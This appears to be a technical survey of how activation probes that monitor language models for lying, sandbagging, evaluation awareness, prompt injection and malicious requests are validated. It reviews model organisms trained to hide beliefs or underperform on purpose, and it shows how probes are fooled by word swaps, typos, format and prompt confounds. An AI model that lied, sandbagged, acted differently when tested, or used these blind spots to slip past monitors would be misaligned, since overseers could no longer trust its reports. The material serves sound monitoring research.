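A developer can reasonably defend a misuse probe on the grounds that it works, because they can check its results against the text. Ritchie and colleagues mention a similar case, brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb without any claim about what the brain represents. This defence is weaker for a probe that targets a hidden state. If the probe relies on a by-product of the state in the training prompts, nothing ensures that the two will still occur together on new traffic. If it relies on the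 information that drives the model's behaviour, the score and the behaviour have a common cause and are more likely to change together.

### Distance from the boundary

One way to look for such a link is to ask more of the classifier than the right answer. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*, set out a method that uses how far each case lies from the classifier's boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance is

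distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For a linear probe, this is the score before the sigmoid, without its sign and divided by a constant.

The prediction comes from signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose the evidence for animals follows a normal distribution with mean +m, the evidence for objects one with mean −m, and both have standard deviation σ. A person who sees evidence x and has no bias should answer "animal" if x is above 0. The logarithm of the odds that it is an animal is

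log odds = 2mx/σ²

With m and σ both equal to 1, evidence of 0.5 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and evidence of 2 gives odds of about 55 to 1. People take longer to respond when the evidence is ambiguous, so if the classifier's boundary matches the one the brain uses, they should respond faster to pictures further from it.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, applied this method across the brain. In their first experiment, 15 people viewed 92 pictures of animals, people, plants and artefacts in a scanner while doing an unrelated task. For each location in the scans, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activity around it to tell animate things from inanimate ones. They recorded the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and, separately, each picture's distance from the classifier's boundary. Another 50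 people, recruited online, sorted the same pictures into animate and inanimate as fast as they could. The researchers then correlated the distances with the median response times, separately for animate and inanimate pictures.

| | Locations where a classifier decoded the category | Distance predicted response times, animate pictures | Distance predicted response times, inanimate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
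| Experiment 1 (92 pictures) | 11,745 | 6,410 | 0 |
| Experiment 2 (118 pictures) | 8,824 | 2,015 | 0 |

So in a large share of the locations where a classifier could decode the category, distance from its boundary did not detectably predict how quickly people decided. The mismatch was larger for finer distinctions. Classifiers distinguished humans from animals at 4,863 locations, and distance predicted response times at none of them.

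Grootswagers and colleagues caution that a missing correlation between distance and response time may mean that the brain reads the information in some other way, or uses it for another task. A correlation shows only that the information is in a suitable format for the decision. Larger or more colourful objects, for example, might lie further from the boundary and also be easier to recognise. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) controlled for one such confound, shape, by choosing pictures in which it was unrelated to animacy, and response times still correlated with distance.

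*Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson, 2015) includes a control worth copying. Each picture had a letter on top of it. In some blocks people judged the picture, and in others they judged whether the letter was a vowel. Distance from the animacy boundary predicted how fast they judged the pictures but not the letters. If it had predicted both, it might have reflected something general, such as how much a picture holds people's attention.

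### The same test on a language model

A standard language model does much the same amount of computation for every token, so its response time reveals little about how close a decision was. Consistency is a better measure. Grootswagers (2022) found that distance predicted people's accuracy as well as their speed, and a researcher can easily ask a model the same question many times. For a probe that detects whether a model holds a statement true, the test could go as follows:

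1. Collect several hundred true and false statements, including some on which the model wavers.
2. Have the model process each statement during an unrelated task, such as translating it, and record which side of the probe's boundary it falls on and how far away.
3. In fresh conversations, ask the model 50 times whether the statement is true, and record the share of "true" answers.
4. Among the true statements, check whether those further on the "true" side get "true" more consistently. Do the same for the false statements and the "false" side.
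5. Repeat the comparison with an unrelated question, such as whether the statement names a person. Distance should not predict how consistently the model answers that.

Any accurate probe would produce a correlation across the whole set, so true and false statements need to be analysed separately. A probe that reads activations just before an answer may simply detect the word the model is about to write, so the activations need to come from a different task. Running the test at every layer would show where the property is decodable but unrelated to the answers, much as the brain maps did.

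Familiarity is the obvious confound. A model probably answers questions about famous facts more consistently, so a probe that detects only how familiar a statement is might pass the test. The researcher should therefore compare statements of similar familiarity. Even then the evidence is correlational, and showing that the model uses the probe's direction requires an intervention such as steering.

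### Behaviours for four states

Some states have no convenient question that a team can ask the model 50 times, so the team has to look for a behaviour that the state would tend to produce. The table gives a candidate behaviour for each of four states that developers might want to monitor. An emotion concept here means an internal representation of an emotion that affects what the model does, whether or not the model feels anything.

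| State | Candidate behaviour | What else could produce it | When the state could exist without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The model contradicts an answer it gives consistently under a neutral prompt | The context changed what the model holds true, or training taught it a reflex | The model also lies under the neutral prompt, or misleads with true statements |
| Suspicion of being tested | It acts differently when someone adds signs of a test and leaves the task unchanged | The signs make the task look less serious or less clear | It suspects a test and would have acted the same way anyway |
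| Intent to take a shortcut | It copies an answer key or edits the tests when an honest route is open | It misread the instructions and thought this was allowed | It looks for a shortcut and finds none |
| Emotion concept, such as distress | Given the option, it ends conversations more often after abuse than after neutral messages of equal length | Training taught it to end abusive conversations | It has no way to leave, or it is writing about a character's distress |

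A team can often test the explanations in the third column by changing the situation. If a model edits the tests because it misread the instructions, telling it plainly that the tests are off limits should stop the edits. Two behaviours with different alternative explanations are better evidence of the state than one behaviour observed twice.

The last column affects how to count errors. Suppose a model intends to take a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 runs but finds one in only 60. A perfect probe would flag those 100 runs and no others. Scored against the behaviour, it would have a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 40/940, or 4.3%, even though all its flags were correct. A run without the behaviour is therefore a good negative only if the model had a real opportunity to show it. Runs without that opportunity are better left unlabelled.

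### Whether anyone can label deception

Some researchers doubt that behaviour can show which label is correct for the states that matter most. One such state is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

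Simpler mechanisms can produce the same behaviour as the state being tested for. A dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden may have a theory about what its owner believes, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching how the dog responds when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to a learned habit. They make the same point about a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything.

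Role-play makes labelling even harder. Researchers often use fictional scenarios to get a model to deceive, and it's unclear whether a model playing a deceiver is deceiving anyone. A prompt may also change what the model represents as true, in which case its false statement isn't deceptive.

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a related worry about beliefs. Asking a model what it believes is insufficient, because it may give the kind of answer that its training rewarded. Its other behaviour provided little evidence, since it consisted only of text. And a prompt can only show how the model behaves in the situation that the prompt creates. The first and third problems remain, but the second has become much less serious since 2023, because agents now edit files, run code and choose between tools, which gives researchers far more behaviour to observe.

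The first of two partial solutions is to choose a narrower state. Knowingly stating a falsehood requires a belief but no intention to deceive, so researchers don't have to establish a motive. They still have to decide whose belief counts when the model plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the default belief, meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question under a neutral prompt and discarded questions where the answer disagreed with the facts. Under this definition, the model is lying if it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat. Other researchers might reasonably choose the character's belief, but a probe's results mean little unless they state which belief they chose.

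The other response to the labelling objection is to expect less of the detector. If its purpose is to catch harmful actions, those actions can serve as labels, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) calls this the weak hope for lie detectors. In the paper's terms, the strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that it has no hidden goal. The labelling objection applies mainly to the strong hope.

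### Models with beliefs that researchers checked first

Cooney and colleagues tried to meet the objection by establishing what the models believed before testing any detector. Researchers often use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The team surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were meant to hide.

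The team built 13 model organisms from two open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some were trained to assume the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Others were trained to do badly on purpose at maths questions in English, or to invent citations on AI safety. For each organism, the team wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and used it to collect the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. A second model made small corrections to these responses. The team then removed the system prompt and trained the organism on the corrected responses, including the written reasoning.

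To check the beliefs, the team discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. For the gender and maths organisms, it also used new tasks in which the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. One was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An organism wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form, but when asked directly, it wrote that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is a good criterion behaviour because the choice of verb form reveals the belief without the organism having to admit to it.

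On such tasks, the Qwen 3.5 gender organisms acted on the belief 60% of the time, and the Qwen 3.6 ones did so 78% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. An older organism that supposedly believed the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

The team then tested four lie detectors on these organisms and on models that were only prompted to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest. Guessing gives 0.50.

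| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the organism's reasoning, reached 0.82 on the organisms. The instruction-trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. That probe also did poorly on the gender task when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, produced the behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 there, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have worsened that probe's performance.

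These labels are better than most, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly circular. To show that a model holds a belief it denies, one must already be able to detect the lie somewhere. The organisms are therefore models whose lies are visible in their reasoning, which favours the detector that reads the reasoning. The team didn't run the new-task check on the four types of organism outside the gender and maths groups, so the labels for those four rest on written reasoning that the team had trained into them. The test set would also have excluded a model that acted in every setting as though it held the false belief, and a developer would particularly want a probe to catch such a model.

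## Finding out what the probe learned from its controlled prompts

A confound can produce a perfect score on controlled prompts. If every false statement in the training data follows an instruction to lie and every true one follows an instruction to be honest, a probe that detects only the instruction will have an AUROC of 1 on held-out prompts of the same kind.

Most likely the fitted probe responds to both the instruction and the falsehood. Let s be 1 when the model states something it holds false and −1 when it states something it holds true. Let c be 1 when the prompt tells it to lie and −1 when the prompt tells it to be honest. Suppose the activations are su + cv plus a little noise, where u and v are vectors at right angles with lengths 1 and 2. In training, s and c always agree, so the positive examples cluster around u + v and the negative ones around −(u + v). Both a difference of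 means and logistic regression then give weights that point along u + v. With w = u + v, the score is

w·x = s‖u‖² + c‖v‖² = s + 4c

The AUROC depends on how instruction and falsehood go together in the test data.

| Test data | Scores of false statements | Scores of true statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and falsehood always agree, as in training | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Instruction and falsehood are unrelated | 5 or −3 | 3 or −5 | 0.75 |
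| Instruction and falsehood always disagree | −3 | 3 | 0 |

An AUROC near 0 therefore means the probe ranks cases by the confound. If the two lengths were swapped, the score would be 4s + c and the AUROC would be 1 in all three rows. So reversing a confound exposes it only if the probe relies on it more than on the state.

### Baselines that never see the activations

The cheapest check is a text-only baseline, trained with the same labels and the same split as the probe. The usual choice weights words by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, a word that occurs n times in a prompt, and in d of the N training prompts, has

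weight = n × log(N/d)

A word that occurs twice in a prompt and appears in 10 of 1,000 training prompts has a weight of about 9.2, while a word found in every prompt has a weight of 0. Logistic regression on these weights gives a baseline for how well vocabulary alone separates the classes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a majority baseline, which always guesses the more common label, and counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both baselines.

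The margin between probes and text classifiers varies a lot. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the sycophancy probes on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another, so those probes may add little. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision whether to intervene beat the text baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned, but clearly afterwards. The baseline used only the prompt, though, so part of the later margin may come from the text of the reasoning.

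A baseline can use features other than words. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read such text (positives) with other moments in the same runs (negatives). A logistic regression on seven numbers, such as how many tool outputs the agent had read and how long the latest one was, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

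In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that a baseline using only four numbers scored 1.000 on injections hidden in a page's code or a tool's output, where their probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four was the change in prompt length compared with the same step without the injection. This change is zero by construction for every clean prompt, and nobody could calculate it on real traffic. A baseline like this shows that the test is too easy, but it isn't a usable detector.

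When a baseline that uses only word counts or text length matches a probe, the probe may still be using something else, but the comparison can't show it. Beating a word-count baseline doesn't prove that a probe reads a state either, because the probe could be detecting a property of the text that word counts miss, such as sarcasm. To learn more, researchers have to change the data.

### Matched length, position and format

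If a probe might be detecting prompt length, the obvious remedy is to make the prompts equally long. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes to detect sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. It used a helpful prompt exactly as long as the sandbagging prompt, so that the probes couldn't learn token positions. It also kept only the maths questions that the model got right under the helpful prompt and wrong under the sandbagging prompt, so every positive example involved a real drop in performance.

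Kale and Vishwanath matched each attack with harmless cases. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. In applications that the training data covered, standard probes ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about injections. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

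Adding such cases to the training data as negatives and slightly changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11% and raised the AUROC to 0.98. The usual test would not have shown the improvement, because every version scores near 1.00 on it. The retrained probe still raised few false alarms in applications that weren't in its training data, but it flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks there, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

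Format has caused particular trouble for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, because researchers often train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context with four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark, real user requests, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and user requests 113, so Devbunova sampled requests to match the questions in length, leaving 1,076 of each.

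The table gives the percentage of each kind that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was evidently detecting the layout of a benchmark question rather than its tone. It almost never classified requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in formal academic language but without that layout.

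Training on all four kinds of prompts is a weaker fix than it appears. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, even though those prompts exist only for evaluation.

There is also some evidence in favour of these probes. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on evaluation-like and deployment-like prompts, then tested it on reworded versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though one model's own accuracy at classifying the prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8% after the rewording. Rewording is a milder test than changing a request's format, because the prompts still come from one dataset and may share features that survive a paraphrase.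 When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly about Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622.

### Tokens that state the answer

Some training texts contain the label outright, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform or written reasoning that mentions a plan to do so. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias with and without such text. Removing it lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

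Filtering leaves some of the evidence in place, because the activations at later tokens depend on the text before them. The researchers therefore also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, AUROC for sandbagging was close to chance at 0.51, down from 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and AUROC for bias was 0.58, down from 0.74. Missing text may not explain the whole drop, since Cooney and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning a model can itself make a probe less accurate.

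A stricter method is to fix what the model writes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a test on models that each hide a secret concept. The user always asks for the same hint, and the researchers force the same neutral reply on every model, so any information about the secret must come from the activations.

Leaked answers can also conceal a confound. In Devbunova's study, the rewriting model included answers in some of the user requests, and the standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94% to 95% of them as evaluation.

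### Lie detectors with both answers under one prompt

With lie detectors, the prompt often reveals whether a response is a lie, because researchers use one prompt to get a lie and another to get the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset to test this. They wrote prompts for 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered questions in one short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona. A judge model, and then the first author, kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona. That left 1,486 questions and, with two answers per question from each model, 8,916 responses.

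In that form, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe can score perfectly just by detecting which kind of prompt came first. The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt comes before one answer that the Earth is round and another that it is flat.

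This removes the prompt as a clue, but it also reverses two other relationships. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction to play the part. To find out which confounds the probes rely on, the team built three more test sets:

- Likelihood: the model sees a quiz whose scoring rule rewards wrong answers, with mostly wrong answers so far, which makes another wrong answer the likelier continuation.
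- Persona belief: the system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to give either answer.
- Instruction-following: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones.

The team ran eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and its own new probe. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

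| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
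| Similar instructions, different fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
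| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe whose score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 had learned from pairs like the Canberra example, which differ only in the instruction. When both answers had the same prompt, there was no difference in instructions for it to detect.

The "Did you lie?" probe fell even further, from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, even though the model wouldn't normally give the false answer there. The unnaturalness of a true answer under a persona prompt therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt stayed near 0.90, probably because the prompt never indicated whether a reply was true in its training data.

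When truth conflicted with an instruction, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers backwards. The exception scored 0.956 but had ranked the ordinary persona answers backwards. The results also vary by model. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the instruction test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4, so a team has to repeat the test on each model it wants to monitor.

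Von Klinski and colleagues designed their new training set to break these links. It contains true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, some of them negated. It also contains yes/no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, such as always saying "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers appear in the data, labelled as correct or incorrect. In these examples, the wrong answer follows the instruction, and the model assigns it a probability of over 99%.

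Without the forced wrong answers, the probe scored 0.885 under the shared persona prompt and 0.105 on the instruction test. With them, it scored 0.976 and 1.000. Leaving out the chemical elements made almost no difference, so the gain came from the forced answers, not the extra topic.

The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, because they built the training set around those confounds. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the training set contained no personas, but it can't rule out untested confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so something other than those three confounds must have misled it.

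The new probe also has limitations. Its AUROC on Gemma 3 was only 0.693 when the prompt gave the model the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. All the persona tests used a single question after a short prompt, so they didn't cover personas that a model may drift into over a long conversation.

### Trigger words and typos

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, edited prompts to find out what probes for malicious requests respond to. On data like their training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless.

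Paraphrasing the edited prompts to change their structure brought accuracy back up, from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. They had also learned trigger words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. When the researchers asked three of the models whether unedited prompts were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes weren't detecting that distinction.

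Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-matching is inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence supports. They varied the layer and the type of classifier, but every training set contrasted blunt harmful requests with everyday instructions. Kale and Vishwanath removed most of the false alarms in their own setting by changing the training data.

A probe may also fail on new data for reasons other than a confound. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin on classifiers for malicious prompts that lost accuracy on held-out datasets. Fomin found shortcuts specific to each dataset, but they didn't account for the loss.

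Typos allow the opposite test, since they change the text but not the request. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added common typos to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, such as hitting a neighbouring key or omitting a full stop, changing about three characters per message. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that reads the last token of the user's message caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the added typos. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

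The position of the typo explains much of this. One mistyped letter rotated the activation vector at that token by 43° to 56°, but within about ten tokens less than 15% of the change remained. Several of the typos were near the end of the message, where the probe was reading. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss in recall from 12 points to 0.9. Another remedy was to append a fixed sentence to the message, read the probe at the end of that sentence, and discard the sentence before the model replied. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Training on prompts with typos reduced it to 3.7 points.

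The typos affected the model less than the probe, but they still affected it. According to Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a judge model found that the intent was unchanged in 94.6% of pairs of clean and mistyped prompts, while only 76.6% of the responses were equivalent. A change in the probe's score is therefore clearly an error if the probe is meant to track the user's intent, but if it is meant to track a state of the model, that state may have changed too.

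### When a cue in the text is good evidence

One reply to all these studies is that a cue in the text can be legitimate evidence. People who want help building a bomb tend to mention bombs, so a monitor that didn't use the word would perform worse.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes good cues from bad ones by whether changing the cue changes the label. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both tend to appear in favourable reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review favourable, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" doesn't. "Pizza" is a cue only because these reviewers happen to like pizza, and other reviewers may not. "Amazing" would stop working only if its meaning changed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that features that affect the label are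 more common in language tasks. Eisenstein concludes that telling the two kinds of cue apart takes knowledge of the subject, because no statistic computed from the training data alone can do it.

For a probe to work on deployment traffic, the cue it relies on has to be about as informative there as it was in training, not just present. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and 1% of all requests are harmful. Flagging every request that contains the phrase then gives a precision of 45%. If the customers are mostly security engineers, and the phrase appears in 10% of their harmless requests, precision falls to 7%, even though the phrase is as common in harmful requests as before.

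The position cues in the prompt-injection data don't meet this condition, because they come from how the benchmark inserts its attacks. A probe that relies on them can still be the better monitor. Kale and Vishwanath tested both probes on applications that neither had seen in training, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the repaired one 74%, because most clean twins scored below such a strict threshold. The standard probe might lose this advantage on real traffic, where an attacker can choose when the injection arrives.

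If a cue is legitimate, a text classifier can use it too, so any reason to prefer a probe has to be practical. Kale and Vishwanath's TF-IDF classifier, trained on the repaired data, distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as their probe. But with a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications, while the probe caught 82%.

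The reply works best for probes that target a property of the text, such as a request for help with a weapon. It can also apply to a sandbagging probe meant only to detect system prompts that tell the model to underperform. It fails for a probe meant to catch a model that underperforms without being told to and never mentions it, because the cue is missing in those cases.

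## Holding out whole datasets

Holding out a whole dataset can expose confounds that nobody suspected, whereas a confound test can only expose one that someone already suspects. This works because an accidental cue in the training datasets often stops predicting the label in a dataset that other people built for another purpose. EEG researchers also test decoders on held-out datasets. The test takes little compute for linear probes, since a team computes the activations once and can then fit each probe in minutes.

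### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

1. Collect datasets that differ in source, genre and author. Each should contain both positive and negative cases, because otherwise a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Choose the layer, the pooling method, the penalty and any rescaling of the activations using only the remaining datasets. A good way is to hold out each of those in turn and see which settings work best on the ones left out.
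4. Train the probe on all the remaining datasets with these settings. Set the threshold on cases kept back from the same datasets, for instance so that it flags 1% of the negative ones.
5. Score the dataset set aside in step 2 once, without changing anything, and record AUROC, recall and the false positive rate.
6. Repeat for every dataset, and report each result and the worst one beside the mean.

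With six datasets, step 3 trains 30 probes for every combination of settings.

A transfer matrix gives more detail. The team trains one probe on each dataset and tests each probe on all the datasets. Each row of the matrix is a training set and each column is a test set. The diagonal cells show how well each probe does on new examples from its own dataset, and the other cells show how well it transfers to the other datasets.

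The datasets have to differ in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) describes probes that were each trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probes may have learned the template.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a team trains lie probes on quiz answers, sales chats and agents' reports, and gets these AUROCs:

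| Trained on | Quiz answers | Sales chats | Agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sales chats | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Agent reports | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The mean AUROC is 0.87 across all nine cells and 0.82 across the six transfer cells. Reporting only these respectable means would hide a serious failure. The probe trained on sales chats ranks a random lie below a random honest report 80% of the time, so anyone using it to find suspicious reports would mostly pick honest ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.80 on the reports, but the team would need labelled reports to know to do this, and the reversed probe would fail on sales chats.

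Even a probe with a high AUROC on another dataset may be useless there if its threshold doesn't transfer. Suppose each threshold flags 1% of honest answers in the probe's own dataset. If the quiz probe's scores all run lower on sales chats, it might catch only 2% of the lies there despite its AUROC of 0.95. If the report probe's scores run higher on quiz answers, it might catch 97% of the lies but also flag 28% of the honest answers. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would hide both problems, so the evaluation has to keep each probe's original threshold as well as its direction.

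The way a team combines AUROC results across datasets also matters. David and colleagues held out each of 29 datasets in turn on Llama 3.1 8B. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, a small neural network had a mean AUROC of 0.844. When the researchers pooled the predictions for those seven and calculated a single AUROC, the network's was 0.747 and a linear probe's was 0.845. A pooled AUROC compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another, and a different trained copy of the probe scored each dataset. The network ranked prompts well within a dataset, but its scores weren't comparable across datasets. The pooled figure is more relevant to deployment, where traffic from different sources is judged against a single threshold.

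### High-stakes conversations and malicious prompts

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o generated the training data, first describing a situation and then writing a user's message about it. The team removed examples that a classifier could label from a few words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, red-teaming prompts and conversations with tool calls.

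At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 1% of traffic were high-stakes, the probe's precision would be about 30%. That is acceptable for a first filter that passes cases to a better monitor, which is the use McKenzie and colleagues recommend.

Their test was easier than real traffic in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the team discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. The team also chose its main type of probe by comparing results on development examples from four of the six test datasets. The other two had no development examples, so they are the cleaner test.

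*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, from jailbreaks to ordinary emails. In cross-validation that mixed all the datasets, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the scores. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The held-out figures may still be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer for some models by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

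Most of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the label can usually be inferred from the source dataset, which makes ordinary cross-validation especially misleading. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the source dataset 89.1% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

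The results for individual datasets vary far more than the averages suggest:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool responses | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| BIPIA | Emails, code and tables, 95% with hidden instructions | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |
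| Enron | Harmless emails | 82.6% |

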